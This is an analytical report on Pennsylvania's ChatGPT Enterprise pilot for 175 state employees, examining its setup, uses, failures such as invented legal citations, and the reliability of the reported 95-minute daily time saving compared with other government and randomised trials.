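# Pennsylvania's ChatGPT Enterprise pilot for state employees and its reported results

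## How the pilot was set up and who took part

In January 2024 Pennsylvania became the first US state to sign an agreement with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Over the following year it gave 175 employees in 14 state agencies access to ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organisations, and studied their experience with it. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania reported in *Lessons from Pennsylvania’s Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) that participants estimated the tool saved them an average of 95 minutes a day, and that 85 percent of them had a positive experience. Because of those results, Governor Josh Shapiro's administration began offering AI tools to many more state workers.

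"The Commonwealth" is the official name for Pennsylvania and its government. The Office of Administration (OA), which handles personnel and IT for other state agencies, ran the pilot.

### The executive order and the Governing Board

Shapiro laid the groundwork on 20 September 2023, when he signed Executive Order 2023-19 at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. *Pennsylvania EO 2023-19 (Governing Use of Gen AI in Pennsylvania)* (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania, 2023) defines generative AI as technology that uses predictive algorithms to create new content, such as text, images or code. Agencies under the governor must weigh ten values whenever they design, buy or deploy it: accuracy, adaptability, employee empowerment, equity and fairness, innovation, alignment with the agency's mission, privacy, proportionality, safety and security, and transparency.

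Some of these values come with concrete duties. Agencies must confirm that the tools produce accurate and verifiable information, and must disclose the use of AI in public-facing services. OA must train the employees who use the tools. Other values, such as adaptability, are closer to statements of attitude. The order does not give anyone the right to sue the state over any of these values.

The order also created the Generative AI Governing Board, made up of twelve senior officials (or their stand-ins) who meet monthly. Five come from the governor's circle, including his chief of staff and general counsel. The other seven are the Secretary of Administration; the state's chief information, information security, data and privacy officers; and one member each from the departments of General Services and Labor & Industry. Unions have no seat, but the Board must give labour organisations a chance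 to comment.

The Board only advises OA. It reviews agencies' requests to use generative AI, checks them for bias and security problems, and makes recommendations. The Secretary of Administration heads OA and chairs the Board, so Neil Weaver, who held the post during the pilot, led both the body that recommended the trial and the agency that carried it out.

The Board first met in October 2023 and soon decided to run a pilot. Harrison MacRae, OA's director of emerging technologies, led the work. In 2026 he told Apolitical, a learning platform for public servants, that there had been few good examples of public employees using tools like ChatGPT, and that staff had already begun to explore them on their own and ask questions. The state could either wait and react or learn from a small trial.

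### The contract with OpenAI

OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Enterprise on 28 August 2023, less than a month before Shapiro signed his order. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Enterprise* (2023), customers got unlimited use of GPT-4, then the company's most capable model, along with encryption and a console for administrators to manage accounts and see usage statistics. OpenAI also promised not to train its models on customers' data. OA spokesman Dan Egan told Jeffers that the state chose this version for its extra security and privacy controls (*Pennsylvania First State to Launch ChatGPT Enterprise Program for Government Employees*).

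The most significant barrier to the project was finding a tool with acceptable contract terms quickly enough for such a fast-moving technology, according to *Employee-Centered Approach to Piloting Generative AI*, the Pennsylvania Office of Administration's 2024 entry for an award from the national association of state chief information officers. To get around this, the state's Chief Information Officer and her office worked with the Department of General Services to use a procurement directive for small-scale technology trials. The directive allowed the state to contract with a supplier for less than a year and within a cost fixed in advance.

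OA also wrote that only one enterprise product then on the market suited the pilot's goals. It did not name the alternatives it had considered, so this claim rests on OA's own judgement. Because the pilot tested only ChatGPT, it could not show whether employees would have done better with a rival product.

The state paid $108,000 for licences, training and support, according to Hakas in *More Pa. government agencies are turning to AI. Critics say that’s risky*. That comes to about $617 for each of the 175 participants. The sum probably excludes the time state staff spent running the pilot and doing the research, and the time participants spent in training and filling in questionnaires.

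The Pennsylvania Office of Administration (OA) chose off-the-shelf ChatGPT instead of having a tool built for the state. In a second award entry, *Empowering Pennsylvania's Workforce with Generative AI*, OA argued that most employees would first encounter generative AI as a general tool within common office software. A general tool also left participants free to try whatever they liked. Because OA had not adapted ChatGPT to the state's workflows or data systems, the pilot tested a general assistant that could not look things up in agency records.

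The original announcement, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration and OpenAI Launch First-in-the-Nation Generative AI Pilot for Commonwealth Employees*, says the pilot was OpenAI's first agreement with a state and the first time Pennsylvania had used generative AI tools for its own employees. OA later added that no other government in the United States had signed a contract for ChatGPT Enterprise before Pennsylvania. Pennsylvania was not the first government whose staff used generative AI. StateScoop noted in *Pennsylvania buys enterprise ChatGPT licenses through unique pilot with OpenAI* that many government agencies already allowed it for certain tasks.

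Only state employees used ChatGPT in the trial. At the launch, the administration promised that residents would not deal with it directly when they contacted a state agency. A resident might still read a letter that an employee had drafted with the tool. Employees could not enter sensitive information, such as residents' personal details.

### Dates and numbers

Published accounts give different start dates for the pilot, mostly because they count from different events. Shapiro announced it on 9 January 2024, and OA emailed its employees that month to ask for volunteers. The first group started using the tool in March, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Timeline of AI Milestones*. The formal study ran from March 2024 to March 2025.

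*A Sandbox for GenAI in the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania*, the Digital Service Network's profile of the project, dates the launch to February 2024 and describes a first phase of about six months. According to the state's report, that phase ran from March to May. The two accounts roughly agree if the six months include the summer before the second phase began in August.

OA first intended to run three phases, ending in December 2024, but it ran two and finished three months later than planned. OA did not explain in either award entry how a contract of under a year covered a twelve-month study, though a renewal or a second short contract would account for it.

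| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | March–May 2024 | August 2024–February 2025 |
| Groups ("cohorts") | 1 | 4 |
| Employees who gave feedback | 56 | 80 |
| Where they worked | OA | OA and other agencies |
| Surveys scheduled | 5 | 6 |

The number of users also grew. The state began with 50 licences for OA staff and planned another 100 for employees elsewhere, making up the total of 150 that Egan quoted to Jeffers in January 2024. OA repeated that figure in its award entry later that year, but by the end of the pilot 175 people had used the tool. The extra 25 people may not have needed extra licences. The state had said from the start that employees outside OA would get theirs for shorter periods, so some licences probably passed from one person to the next.

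The table covers only the 136 of 175 employees who gave feedback. The other 39, or 22 percent, had access but do not appear in the survey results. Some of them may have had a different role from the start. In 2024 OA described a "collaboration group", whose members moved through the pilot together and answered regular surveys, and an "exploration group", whose members tested one specific use or reviewed the tool from a specialist perspective, such as security or accessibility. Members of the exploration group commented only when the occasion arose. OA has not published the size of that group, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 39 had no survey to answer and how many lost interest.

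### Who took part

The state appears never to have published a full list of the 14 agencies, and nine remain unidentified. The five known participants are OA and four that joined later: the departments of General Services, Health, Insurance, and Labor & Industry. The state named those four in December 2024, when it announced a training agreement with the non-profit InnovateUS.

OA staff made up all of phase 1, which accounted for 41 percent of those who gave feedback, and phase 2 began with the remaining OA volunteers. The 13 other agencies therefore shared at most 80 respondents, an average of about six each. The findings are weighted towards the personnel and IT specialists of one central office and provide little information about any other single agency.

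All participants were volunteers. Those who answered OA's email filled in a short screening survey, and the pilot team then picked the first cohort by hand to get a range of job types. In phase 2, the team added OA's other volunteers on a rolling basis and invited people from outside OA as capacity allowed. The later cohorts added policy teams, legal counsel and administrative staff. *How more than 3,000 Pennsylvania state government employees are using AI* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) also mentions construction project managers. Some participants belonged to union bargaining units.

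Participants tended to be between 35 and 54 and to hold a postgraduate degree. Their experience with ChatGPT varied much more, and 48 percent had never used it before.

The participants were volunteers. OA argued in its 2024 award entry that voluntary participation ensured feedback that reflected employees' experiences. It may well have made the answers more candid, but not more typical, since employees who dislike the idea of AI at work, or have no time for it, are less likely to reply to the email. In its final report, the state warned that the participants were not a representative sample and that their experience does not predict that of other employees. The governor's workforce numbers about 80,000, so roughly one employee in 450 took part.

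### Training, research and the division of work

Each cohort began with guidelines and a live introductory session. OpenAI's staff then taught workshops on the product and on prompt engineering, which means wording requests so that the model gives useful answers. OA held weekly office hours and helped small groups work out which of their problems suited the tool. It also ran a monthly seminar on broader AI topics, such as federal policy and energy use, which participants often suggested.

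The workshops seem to have helped at least some participants. Kaylene Wance, who builds online courses at OA, said in the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Leads the Way in Responsible, Ethical Use of AI* that her results improved dramatically after the workshops taught her to write better prompts. But MacRae told the Digital Service Network that some participants felt as if they were "on an island", with no colleagues nearby to learn from. A state that hands out licences without this support may not get the same results.

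The Commonwealth Office of Digital Experience (CODE PA), the state's digital service team, conducted the research. Its researchers, led by Terence Milstead, did not assign tasks to participants. Milstead said they wanted to see which uses would emerge when people "were simply given a license".

They gathered feedback in three ways:

- **Surveys.** Participants received a questionnaire of about 15 minutes every other week for roughly eight weeks, and an exit survey at the end of the pilot. The team collected 599 responses, or about 4.4 for each of the 136 people who gave feedback, so a fair number of questionnaires went unanswered.
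- **Focus groups.** The researchers held these weekly and invited everyone.
- **Interviews.** They spoke one-on-one with selected participants, in phase 1 only. OA had counted 12 such interviews by the time of its 2024 award entry.

In the early months, the team also collected 53 audio recordings, in which employees talked through their most and least helpful uses, and 69 logs of ChatGPT sessions. The logs are the closest thing in the study to direct observation, but employees chose to submit the sessions they had found most valuable.

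OA ran the pilot day to day and dealt with OpenAI, the CIO's Office set the pilot's direction, and the Governor's Office and the Governing Board oversaw it. OpenAI both sold the product and trained the employees who would evaluate it. This is fairly common when an organisation buys software, and CODE PA, not OpenAI, analysed the employees' answers.

Carnegie Mellon University had an advisory role. Shapiro announced a partnership with its Block Center for Technology and Society on the day he signed the executive order, and later that month the state recruited a research centre at Penn State to advise the Board. The Block Center says it ran workshops for Board members on subjects such as privacy and procurement, and met monthly with OA's director of emerging technologies to discuss topics including the pilot. Carnegie Mellon reported in *Shapiro Unveils AI Pilot Program Results at Carnegie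 Mellon* that six graduate students also compared Pennsylvania's AI goals with those of neighbouring states and built a tool for matching problems to suitable AI products. Neither account mentions the university collecting or analysing the participants' answers, so the pilot's findings are the state's assessment of its own project.

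## What employees used ChatGPT for, and where it failed

Participants mostly used ChatGPT to work with text. In its final report, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania broke down the uses that employees described in their biweekly surveys:

| Use | Share of reported uses |
|---|---|
| Writing, generating text, drafting emails | 36% |
| Research, exploring ideas, learning about new topics | 27% |
| Summarising | 13% |
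| Coding, Excel and other technical work | 8% |
| Problem solving | 7% |
| Generating images | 6% |
| Other | 3% |

These are shares of reported uses, not of employees or hours, so a quick email could count as much as a week's work on a policy.

The state's claim that employees found ChatGPT most useful for work unique to the public sector seems overstated, since office workers everywhere draft emails and summarise documents. Several of the state's examples would fit a private company just as well. A communications employee with a tight deadline used ChatGPT to sketch ideas for a public health campaign, and found it very useful for brainstorming but unsuitable for a finished product. Another team asked it for an outline of an accessibility plan that agencies could share, and got a "bare bones starting point" that saved time at the beginning but still needed a lot of human work.

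Coding made up a small share of uses. In their first survey, 13 participants reported using ChatGPT for coding, and seven rated it "extremely helpful", according to the Pennsylvania Office of Administration's 2024 award entry. Some were full-time developers, and others were programme analysts learning to work with data. One employee, whose team was taking over hundreds of printers and scanners, used a script to help list the active ones instead of checking each device by hand. Another team used ChatGPT to work out business requirements from decades-old code, the Digital Service Network reported.

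### Consolidating the IT policies

Companies that sold technology to the state had to comply with 93 IT policies, which ran to more than 500 pages. In January 2025 OA merged them into 34 and gave them simpler titles.

Accounts differ on what ChatGPT contributed to the merger. The state's final report credits pilot participants with using it to help consolidate the policies. *Modernizing Procurement and Policy to Drive Efficiency* (2025), an award entry by the digital service team CODE PA, says OA's governance, risk and compliance staff used it to help assess the hundreds of pages. The Digital Service Network described one participant who "explored" cutting 94 policies to 30 by looking for overlapping language. But *Getting Stuff Done*, a Shapiro Administration press release from early 2025, mentions AI only for the next step, when OA would rewrite the merged policies. Most likely, ChatGPT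 helped staff find overlaps, and staff decided what to merge.

One participant described asking ChatGPT to write a policy on privileged user access, meaning accounts with special powers over a computer system. The employee asked for it to follow NIST 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and then compared the draft with the state's existing policy. The two mostly agreed, but the draft covered some points that the state's version lacked, and the team adopted some of them.

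At the March 2025 news conference on the pilot's results, Shapiro said the pilot had helped consolidate state technology policies, reducing their number by 60 percent, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. That is consistent with the drop from 93 policies to 34, a cut of 63 percent. But merging policies does not necessarily make them shorter, and the state also used the 60 percent figure for a reduction in length, from over 500 pages to around 200. In its 2025 award entry, the Pennsylvania Office of Administration called the page reduction a goal. CODE PA's entry said in one passage that the project had already cut policy documentation by 60 percent, but in others that the cut was a target and still underway. Neither entry includes a final page count. When Shapiro spoke, the state had reduced the number of policies but had not yet shown that vendors had less to read.

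### Checking job classifications

Human resources staff have to match each position description, which sets out an employee's duties, to one of the state's official job classifications. They used to do this by sorting through thousands of documents and internal standards.

An HR employee built a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user tailors to a particular purpose with instructions and optional reference documents. It could evaluate 3,600 position descriptions and suggest an answer to a question about a job's classification. The employee asked it to explain any suggestion that seemed wrong, then drew on their own expertise and consulted colleagues before deciding.

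OA wrote that generative AI had made classifications more accurate, but gave no error rates from before or after. In its report, the state gave 3,600 as the number of descriptions the tool could evaluate. StateScoop's *How Pennsylvania reduced hiring time by 35%* called them descriptions of open positions, though the state had not said it had 3,600 vacancies.

The Digital Service Network also reported that an HR team had rebuilt its process for writing job descriptions and automated an estimated 80 percent of it with standardised language, though the profile does not explain the estimate. Milstead, the lead researcher, helped the team build a custom tool called the "Strategic Communication Advisor".

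### Matching federal workers to state jobs

In early 2025 the federal government began dismissing large numbers of employees. On 5 March Shapiro ordered OA to treat relevant federal experience as equivalent to state experience in job applications, so OA had to work out which federal jobs corresponded to which state ones.

HR staff used generative AI to analyse the qualifications for the jobs agencies most wanted to fill and to identify comparable federal positions. The results went into a website for federal workers, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Administration's *More Former Federal Employees Are Choosing the Commonwealth* (2026). The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's AI timeline dates this work to February 2025, shortly before the order.

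Miranda Martin, OA's director of talent management, described work that people did, and did not mention AI, in her written testimony for the Pennsylvania House Democratic Policy Committee's *Supporting Federal Workers* (2025). One of her bureaus researched federal job titles and listed state equivalents based on the definition of the work. OA added two questions about federal experience to its application form so that evaluators could compare an applicant's background with a job's minimum requirements. Recruiters advised federal workers directly and planned to attend 87 events by the end of the year.

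OA's 2025 award entry describes the matching project, then reports that agencies hired nearly 120 people with federal experience from March to May. The total reached 1,350 by mid-2026. Both figures include everyone hired with federal experience, whether or not the AI-assisted list helped them find a job. Federal employment in Pennsylvania also fell by 8,900 between January 2025 and June 2026, so the state would probably have attracted many more such applicants even without the list.

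### The claim about faster hiring

Shapiro also said the pilot had allowed his administration to cut the time needed to bring in a new employee by 30 days. OA's average time to hire fell by a similar amount, from 90 days in January 2023 to 58 at the end of March 2025, but most of that drop came before the first pilot group started using ChatGPT in March 2024.

| Date | Average days to hire | Stage of the pilot |
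|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 90 | Not yet planned |
| Second half of 2023 | 66 | No users yet |
| 30 June 2024 | 62 | Between phases 1 and 2 |
| End of March 2025 | 58 | Ending |
| 30 June 2025 | 54 | Over |
| April 2026 | 52 | Over; wider rollout underway |

The Pennsylvania Office of Administration (OA) announced the 66-day average in *Shapiro Administration Reduces Hiring Time for State Employees by Over 25 Percent*. The release has no date, but the events it describes as happening "this year" took place in 2023. By then OA had already cut 24 of the 32 days. ChatGPT can therefore account for at most eight days of the reduction, and other changes were still speeding up hiring during the pilot.

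The effort to hire faster began on 31 January 2023, when Shapiro ordered agencies to refund application fees if they took too long to process permits and licences. The risk of losing money gave agencies a strong reason to fill vacancies. According to the Pennsylvania Office of Administration (OA) report *Pennsylvania's Permitting, Licensing, and Certification Hiring Project* (2024), OA tracked about 6,300 positions on a new dashboard, held weekly calls with the agencies in greatest need and postponed parts of the background check until after a job offer. It also limited most job postings to five days and held events where candidates could get an interview and a conditional offer on the spot.

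The Pennsylvania Office of Administration did not mention AI when it announced the 62-day average in *Shapiro Administration Achieves Fastest Hiring Pace in Six Years* (2024). In spring 2025, it listed AI last among six measures in *Shapiro Administration Reduces Time to Hire by 35 Percent*. A few months later, it wrote in *Shapiro Administration Cuts Hiring Time by 40 Percent* that HR staff had "more recently" started to pilot AI in parts of recruitment.

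The classification tool is even less likely to have had a large effect on OA's average hiring time because, as StateScoop noted, OA counts from the posting of a job to an offer. Staff would normally settle a job's classification and description before posting it, so most of the time saved on that work would not show up in the average.

AI may have saved time during interviews, which can take up to 30 days. HR staff used it to draft questions and summarise notes, according to Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania turns to AI to help reduce time-to-hire* (2025). But OA also had a tool that automatically emailed candidates to schedule interviews, and nobody has separated the effects of the two. In its own award entry, OA was more cautious than the governor, saying that the classification work contributed to a "broader time-to-hire initiative".

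### Wrong answers and other failures

Some of the most serious failures involved legal research. ChatGPT repeatedly gave one participant court cases that seemed to fit the question exactly but did not exist or did not contain the law described. Asking more specific questions and correcting ChatGPT did not solve the problem. The participant wrote that its answers on legal issues were "almost never correct". False statements that a language model presents as fact are called hallucinations.

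Another participant asked for sources, got links that were inaccurate or made up, and had to check the facts by hand. Someone else, who habitually double-checked everything, noticed that ChatGPT had invented the number of years of legal experience required for certain positions. That error matters for the HR projects, which depend on accurate job requirements.

ChatGPT also handled some PDFs and images poorly. When one employee tried to extract text from a PDF and number its sentences, the output was broken and full of stray spaces, so the employee did the job manually. Another employee tried to make an avatar, but the images kept including a nose ring. One revision changed the person's gender, and a third request to remove the ring also removed much of the lips. MacRae told state legislators about the same problems with images, citations and PDFs in May 2025, according to the Pennsylvania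 House Democrats' *House Communications & Technology Committee discusses Pennsylvania's AI Pilot Program*.

The state suggested specialised software for these tasks. It also noted that OpenAI had released updates that addressed some of the problems, but too late for much of the pilot. No participant's results included Deep Research, an OpenAI feature that searches the web and writes longer reports with sources. The failures therefore reflect the tools of 2024 and early 2025, and may not predict how often later versions make the same mistakes.

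Participants praised ChatGPT most for writing, brainstorming and summarising, but they also named these uses most often when asked where it had fallen short. Writing, research and summarising made up 76 percent of reported uses, so they would account for most of the reported failures even if they failed no more often than other uses. The state did not publish a failure rate for each use, so the results don't show where employees needed to be most careful.

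Even when ChatGPT was most helpful, participants usually had to edit its output. Most often, they added nuance from their own experience.

### Why employees used it less than they expected

At the start of the pilot, participants expected to use ChatGPT for six tasks on average, but in the biweekly surveys they reported half as many. The true number may be somewhat higher, since many of those surveys went unanswered. Still, these were volunteers who had wanted to try the tool, and the researchers identified five barriers to using it.

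Some employees distrusted the output because of its inaccuracy, especially after they had seen hallucinations. Habit was another obstacle. One long-serving employee had nothing against ChatGPT but kept forgetting it was there, even when stuck on a problem. Others lacked time to learn, including one with a sudden rush of work who thought ChatGPT would probably help but could not spare the hours to work out how.

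Some participants also found ChatGPT hard to learn. One compared the experience to being taught data analysis in Excel before learning how to open a workbook. Finally, employees were unsure what data they were allowed to upload and how ChatGPT stored what they entered, although the state had already issued guidance and agreed on protections with OpenAI.

MacRae told the Digital Service Network that these barriers affected adoption far more than the type of work someone did. If he is right, a successful project in one HR office does not mean that other HR offices will adopt the tool as readily. The state's examples show that an employee could build a useful classification tool, or use a ChatGPT draft to find gaps in a security policy. But the state chose which examples to publish, so they can't be used to estimate how common such successes were. The researchers followed only people who had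 ChatGPT, so nobody knows how long OA would have needed to merge its policies or match the federal jobs without it.

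## How the 95-minute figure was obtained and how it compares with other trials

The 95-minute figure is an average of participants' own estimates. In the pilot's exit survey, employees estimated that they used ChatGPT for 35 minutes a day and that it saved them 95 minutes a day. Nobody timed their work, and the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania marked both numbers as estimates in its report.

An interim figure from 2024 was higher, at an average saving of 105 minutes a day. The Pennsylvania Office of Administration (OA) reported it in its first award entry, when 57 people were taking part in the regular surveys. The later drop to 95 minutes could reflect a different mix of people, because later cohorts included other agencies and other kinds of job. The survey question may also have changed, but OA did not publish the exact wording used for either figure, so the drop does not necessarily mean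 that ChatGPT had become less useful.

A few very large answers can also move an average like this. One employee claimed to have saved 240 minutes by using ChatGPT to break high-level requirements into smaller tasks for software developers. The employee who used a script to list active printers claimed 300 minutes. The script may well have saved that much time, but it did so once, not every day. If one person in a group of 57 answers 300 instead of 60, the average rises by about four minutes. By contrast, the 13 participants who reported coding in their first survey put their saving at 42 minutes. OA published no median, which would have better shown what a typical participant saved.

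More than 85 percent of participants called their experience "somewhat positive" or "very positive". The comments were more mixed. One participant saw the benefit of ChatGPT but could not see how it fitted into their daily tasks, and another got "wonky results" that were easier to find and verify without it. From the exit survey, the researchers sorted participants into four types:

| Type | How they used ChatGPT | Share |
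|---|---|---|
| Superusers | Consistently, for many tasks | 30% |
| Specific, consistent users | For one or two particular tasks | 18% |
| Sporadic, general users | As needed, for no particular task | 48% |
| Nonusers | Never started, or stopped | 4% |

The types did not correspond to job, education or demographic group. The state warned that the 4 percent figure for nonusers is probably too low, because people who had given up on ChatGPT may have ignored the survey. The same problem would tend to inflate the satisfaction rate and the time saving.

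### From minutes a day to hours a week

The state's report gave the 95 minutes as a daily average. A week after the governor presented the results, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration’s Generative AI Pilot for State Workers* stated that employees saved 95 minutes "on days they used generative AI", although the subheading still read "per day". OA's second award entry applied the same qualification to both the 35-minute and 95-minute figures, and the state kept it later in 2025 in *Under Governor Shapiro’s Leadership, Pennsylvania is Leading the Nation in AI Readiness*.

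The 95-minute saving applies only to days when an employee used ChatGPT, so the weekly total depends on how many days they used it. At the news conference, Shapiro said the saving was 95 minutes every day and converted it to eight hours a week or 30 hours a month, according to StateScoop's *ChatGPT saving staff 8 hours per week, Pennsylvania governor says*. Those totals are right only for someone who used ChatGPT on all five working days. Government Technology's *Pennsylvania’s GenAI Pilot* also gave the saving as 95 minutes a day, without limiting it to days of use.

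It is also unclear whether the 95-minute figure already accounts for the 35 minutes participants spent using the tool. The state did not explain this in its report or award entries, and neither did Route Fifty's *Pennsylvania governor says AI has ‘real promise’* (2025), which gave both figures. The net saving is 95 minutes if employees compared the whole time a task took with and without ChatGPT, but 60 minutes if they counted only the manual work they avoided.

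The first reading is more natural but implies a bigger speed-up. Work that would have taken 130 minutes by hand would have taken 35 with ChatGPT, almost four times as fast. On the second reading, the work went a little under three times as fast with ChatGPT. Any time spent editing outside ChatGPT would lower both ratios.

| Days of use per week | Weekly saving at 95 minutes | Weekly saving at 60 minutes |
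|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.9 hours | 5 hours |
| 3 | 4.8 hours | 3 hours |
| 2 | 3.2 hours | 2 hours |
| 1 | 1.6 hours | 1 hour |

The state has not published how many days a week participants used ChatGPT, but nearly half of them were sporadic users. If superusers opened it every working day, specific users on three days and sporadic users on one, the average would be 2.5 days a week, or about four hours at 95 minutes a day. Those frequencies are guesses, but eight hours a week would require almost everyone to use it every working day.

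The state also reported that ChatGPT cut working time to under 15 minutes in 58 percent of cases. That is the time a task took with ChatGPT, not the time saved. The percentage covers only the uses that employees picked as their most helpful, a qualification that Government Technology left out.

### Limits of the survey

To estimate time saved, employees had to guess how long a task would have taken without ChatGPT. The pilot had no comparison group of similar employees working without it, so the researchers could not check those guesses against actual working times. The session logs were hand-picked, so they can't be used to calculate a daily average, and the state published no usage statistics that would confirm the 35 minutes.

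Participants had volunteered, and some hoped to keep the tool, which gave them a reason, perhaps an unconscious one, to give generous estimates. One wrote in the survey that they regretted the pilot was ending. The state's own digital service team analysed the answers for an administration that had promoted the project from the start. This is not evidence of manipulation, but an outside team with the raw data could have tested how much the average depended on a few enthusiasts.

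The missing answers are a bigger problem. Of the 175 people with access, 39 gave no feedback, and the state did not report how many of the other 136 completed the exit survey. If all 136 did, and the 39 saved no time, the average would fall from 95 to 74 minutes.

The average could be lower still. The rounded shares of the four user types (30, 18, 48 and 4 percent) cannot come from fewer than 50 people. If only 50 answered and nobody else saved any time, the average across all 175 is 27 minutes. This assumption is deliberately harsh, since some people who skipped the survey surely found ChatGPT useful, but the published data do not rule out an average well below 95 minutes.

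The state acknowledged that the sample was not representative. Participants also used the tools of 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones could save more than 95 minutes.

The survey also did not establish what employees did with the time they reported saving. Shapiro suggested that they could handle more complex cases or spend longer on the phone with residents, but the state published no data on whether they did.

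### Similar trials in other governments

North Carolina's state treasurer ran the closest equivalent, a ChatGPT pilot from March to June 2025. According to the NC Department of State Treasurer's *Lessons from NC Treasurer’s Office Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025), the 36 employees who gave feedback estimated that they saved 15 to 30 minutes a day at first and 30 to 60 minutes or more by the end. As in Pennsylvania, 85 percent had a positive experience, 48 percent were sporadic users and 4 percent were nonusers.

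North Carolina's results are weaker confirmation of Pennsylvania's than they appear. A university institute analysed the North Carolina data, which is an improvement on Pennsylvania's arrangement, but it modelled its approach on Pennsylvania's and reused much of the text of Pennsylvania's report. One comment credited to a North Carolina participant, about a final product "more fitting for the target audience", appears word for word in both reports.

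North Carolina Treasurer Brad Briner said the tool had raised productivity by about 10 percent in the early phases, according to the North State Journal's *State treasurer shares report on OpenAI pilot program* (2025). Ten percent of an eight-hour day is 48 minutes, so the figure may just restate the survey estimates. By April 2026, as he extended AI to the whole department, Briner claimed gains of "up to 10%" in certain divisions, according to Route Fifty's *North Carolina Treasurer’s office expands use of AI throughout the agency* (2026).

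The British government ran a much larger trial from October to December 2024, giving 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. In the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day, and 17 percent noticed no clear saving. The average comes from 7,115 survey responses, in which people chose from ranges of time. The analysts counted everyone in the top range, "more than an hour", as saving exactly 60 minutes, so the average could not have reached Pennsylvania's 95 minutes.

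The Department for Business and Trade, one of the participating departments, examined its own 1,000 licences more closely. About 30 percent of them went to randomly chosen staff rather than volunteers. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) draws on usable week-long diaries from 300 people, who recorded how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The analysts took the difference between the two, then counted the time as a loss if the employee had not used the output or had done the task only because Copilot was available.

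These corrections reduced the average saving on a brainstorming task from 2.1 hours to 0.5 and changed image generation from a saving of 1.5 hours to a loss of half an hour. The department did not publish a daily total, but multiplying the average saving for each type of task by the number of diary entries gives a rough estimate of 4.6 hours saved per person over the week without the corrections and two hours with them, or about 24 minutes per working day. Pennsylvania has not described any comparable corrections.

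The department also observed 11 people doing set tasks. Copilot users summarised reports in under 13 minutes, compared with almost 42 for non-users, and their summaries were better. But they took longer to analyse data in Excel and made more mistakes. With so few participants, differences in skill could explain much of this. The evaluators found no robust evidence that time savings had raised productivity, though they had collected little data on that.

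The Department for Work and Pensions, which also took part in the British trial, added a comparison group. For *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), the department surveyed 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 colleagues without it. After adjusting for differences such as grade, job type and interest in AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. That figure is the average of separate estimates for eight tasks, so it may not represent a total for the day. The times were still self-reported, and Copilot had gone to staff who volunteered or whose colleagues nominated them.

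### Experiments that tested the effect of AI

The best evidence on office work comes from a six-month experiment with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, reported in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). Half of the workers, chosen at random, got Copilot. Microsoft's software logged how long everyone spent on email, meetings and documents, so the results did not depend on workers' memory or enthusiasm.

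Workers with access to Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, or about 16 minutes per working day. This average includes people who rarely or never opened the tool. For those who used it in at least half of the weeks, the researchers estimated a reduction of 3.6 hours a week, or 43 minutes a day. Time in meetings did not change significantly. The researchers found some evidence that people finished documents faster, but the overall estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

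Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells Copilot, though random assignment and logged data limit how much this could have affected the results. The study also did not measure total time saved, which matters more for the comparison with Pennsylvania. An employee might have saved time on research, which the email figures would not capture, or used the time saved on email to check Copilot's work on other tasks.

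A smaller experiment gives a reason to distrust self-reported time savings. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at the AI evaluation organisation METR studied 16 software developers working on 246 real tasks, and randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had cut their working time by 20 percent, but tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use it.

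The developers recorded their hours task by task, and the researchers reviewed a sample of screen recordings. The developers were wrong in their overall impression at the end, and Pennsylvania's exit survey asked for the same kind of estimate. The slowdown does not show that ChatGPT slowed Pennsylvania's employees down, because the developers were experts working on large, complicated projects they knew well, while state employees mostly drafted and summarised text. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the slowdown to other settings.

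The slowdown may not have lasted even for developers. In a follow-up using late-2025 tools, METR (2026) estimated that returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI and newly recruited ones 4 percent less. The uncertainty range for each estimate included a slowdown of up to 9 percent. METR still concluded that AI had probably sped developers up, perhaps by much more for the people and tasks missing from the experiment.

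The follow-up did not restore METR's confidence in self-reports. Respondents to a separate METR survey (2026) estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they had the earlier experiment in mind.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Saving per day | What it covers | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
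| Commonwealth of Pennsylvania | 95 minutes | Days of use only | None |
| NC Department of State Treasurer | 30–60+ minutes | Users' estimates at the end | None |
| Government Digital Service | 26 minutes | Users' estimates, capped at 60 | None |
| Department for Business and Trade | About 24 minutes (calculated above) | One week of diaries, with corrections | None for the diaries |
| Dillon and colleagues | About 16 minutes | Logged email time only | Random |

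Much of the gap between Pennsylvania and Britain could come from which days were counted rather than from how useful the tools were. On a typical working day, only about 30 percent of licence holders at the Department for Business and Trade used Copilot. If Pennsylvania's employees had used ChatGPT equally rarely, 95 minutes on each day of use would average 29 minutes per working day, close to the British 26. They may well have used it more often, since they had all volunteered, and their average would then be higher.

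The British cap of 60 minutes also lowered the average, though it probably can't explain the whole difference. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 30 percent of users said they saved more than an hour a day. If the other answers are counted at the middle of their ranges, those users would have had to save more than four hours a day each to bring the average up to 95 minutes.

Some of the difference may be real. ChatGPT and Copilot are separate products, and the training and support that Pennsylvania gave its participants could matter a lot. Dillon and colleagues found that the average worker used Copilot in 6 percent of weeks at one firm and 75 percent at another, and that where people worked explained their usage better than their industry or previous habits did. They suspected that training and management played a part but could not measure either.

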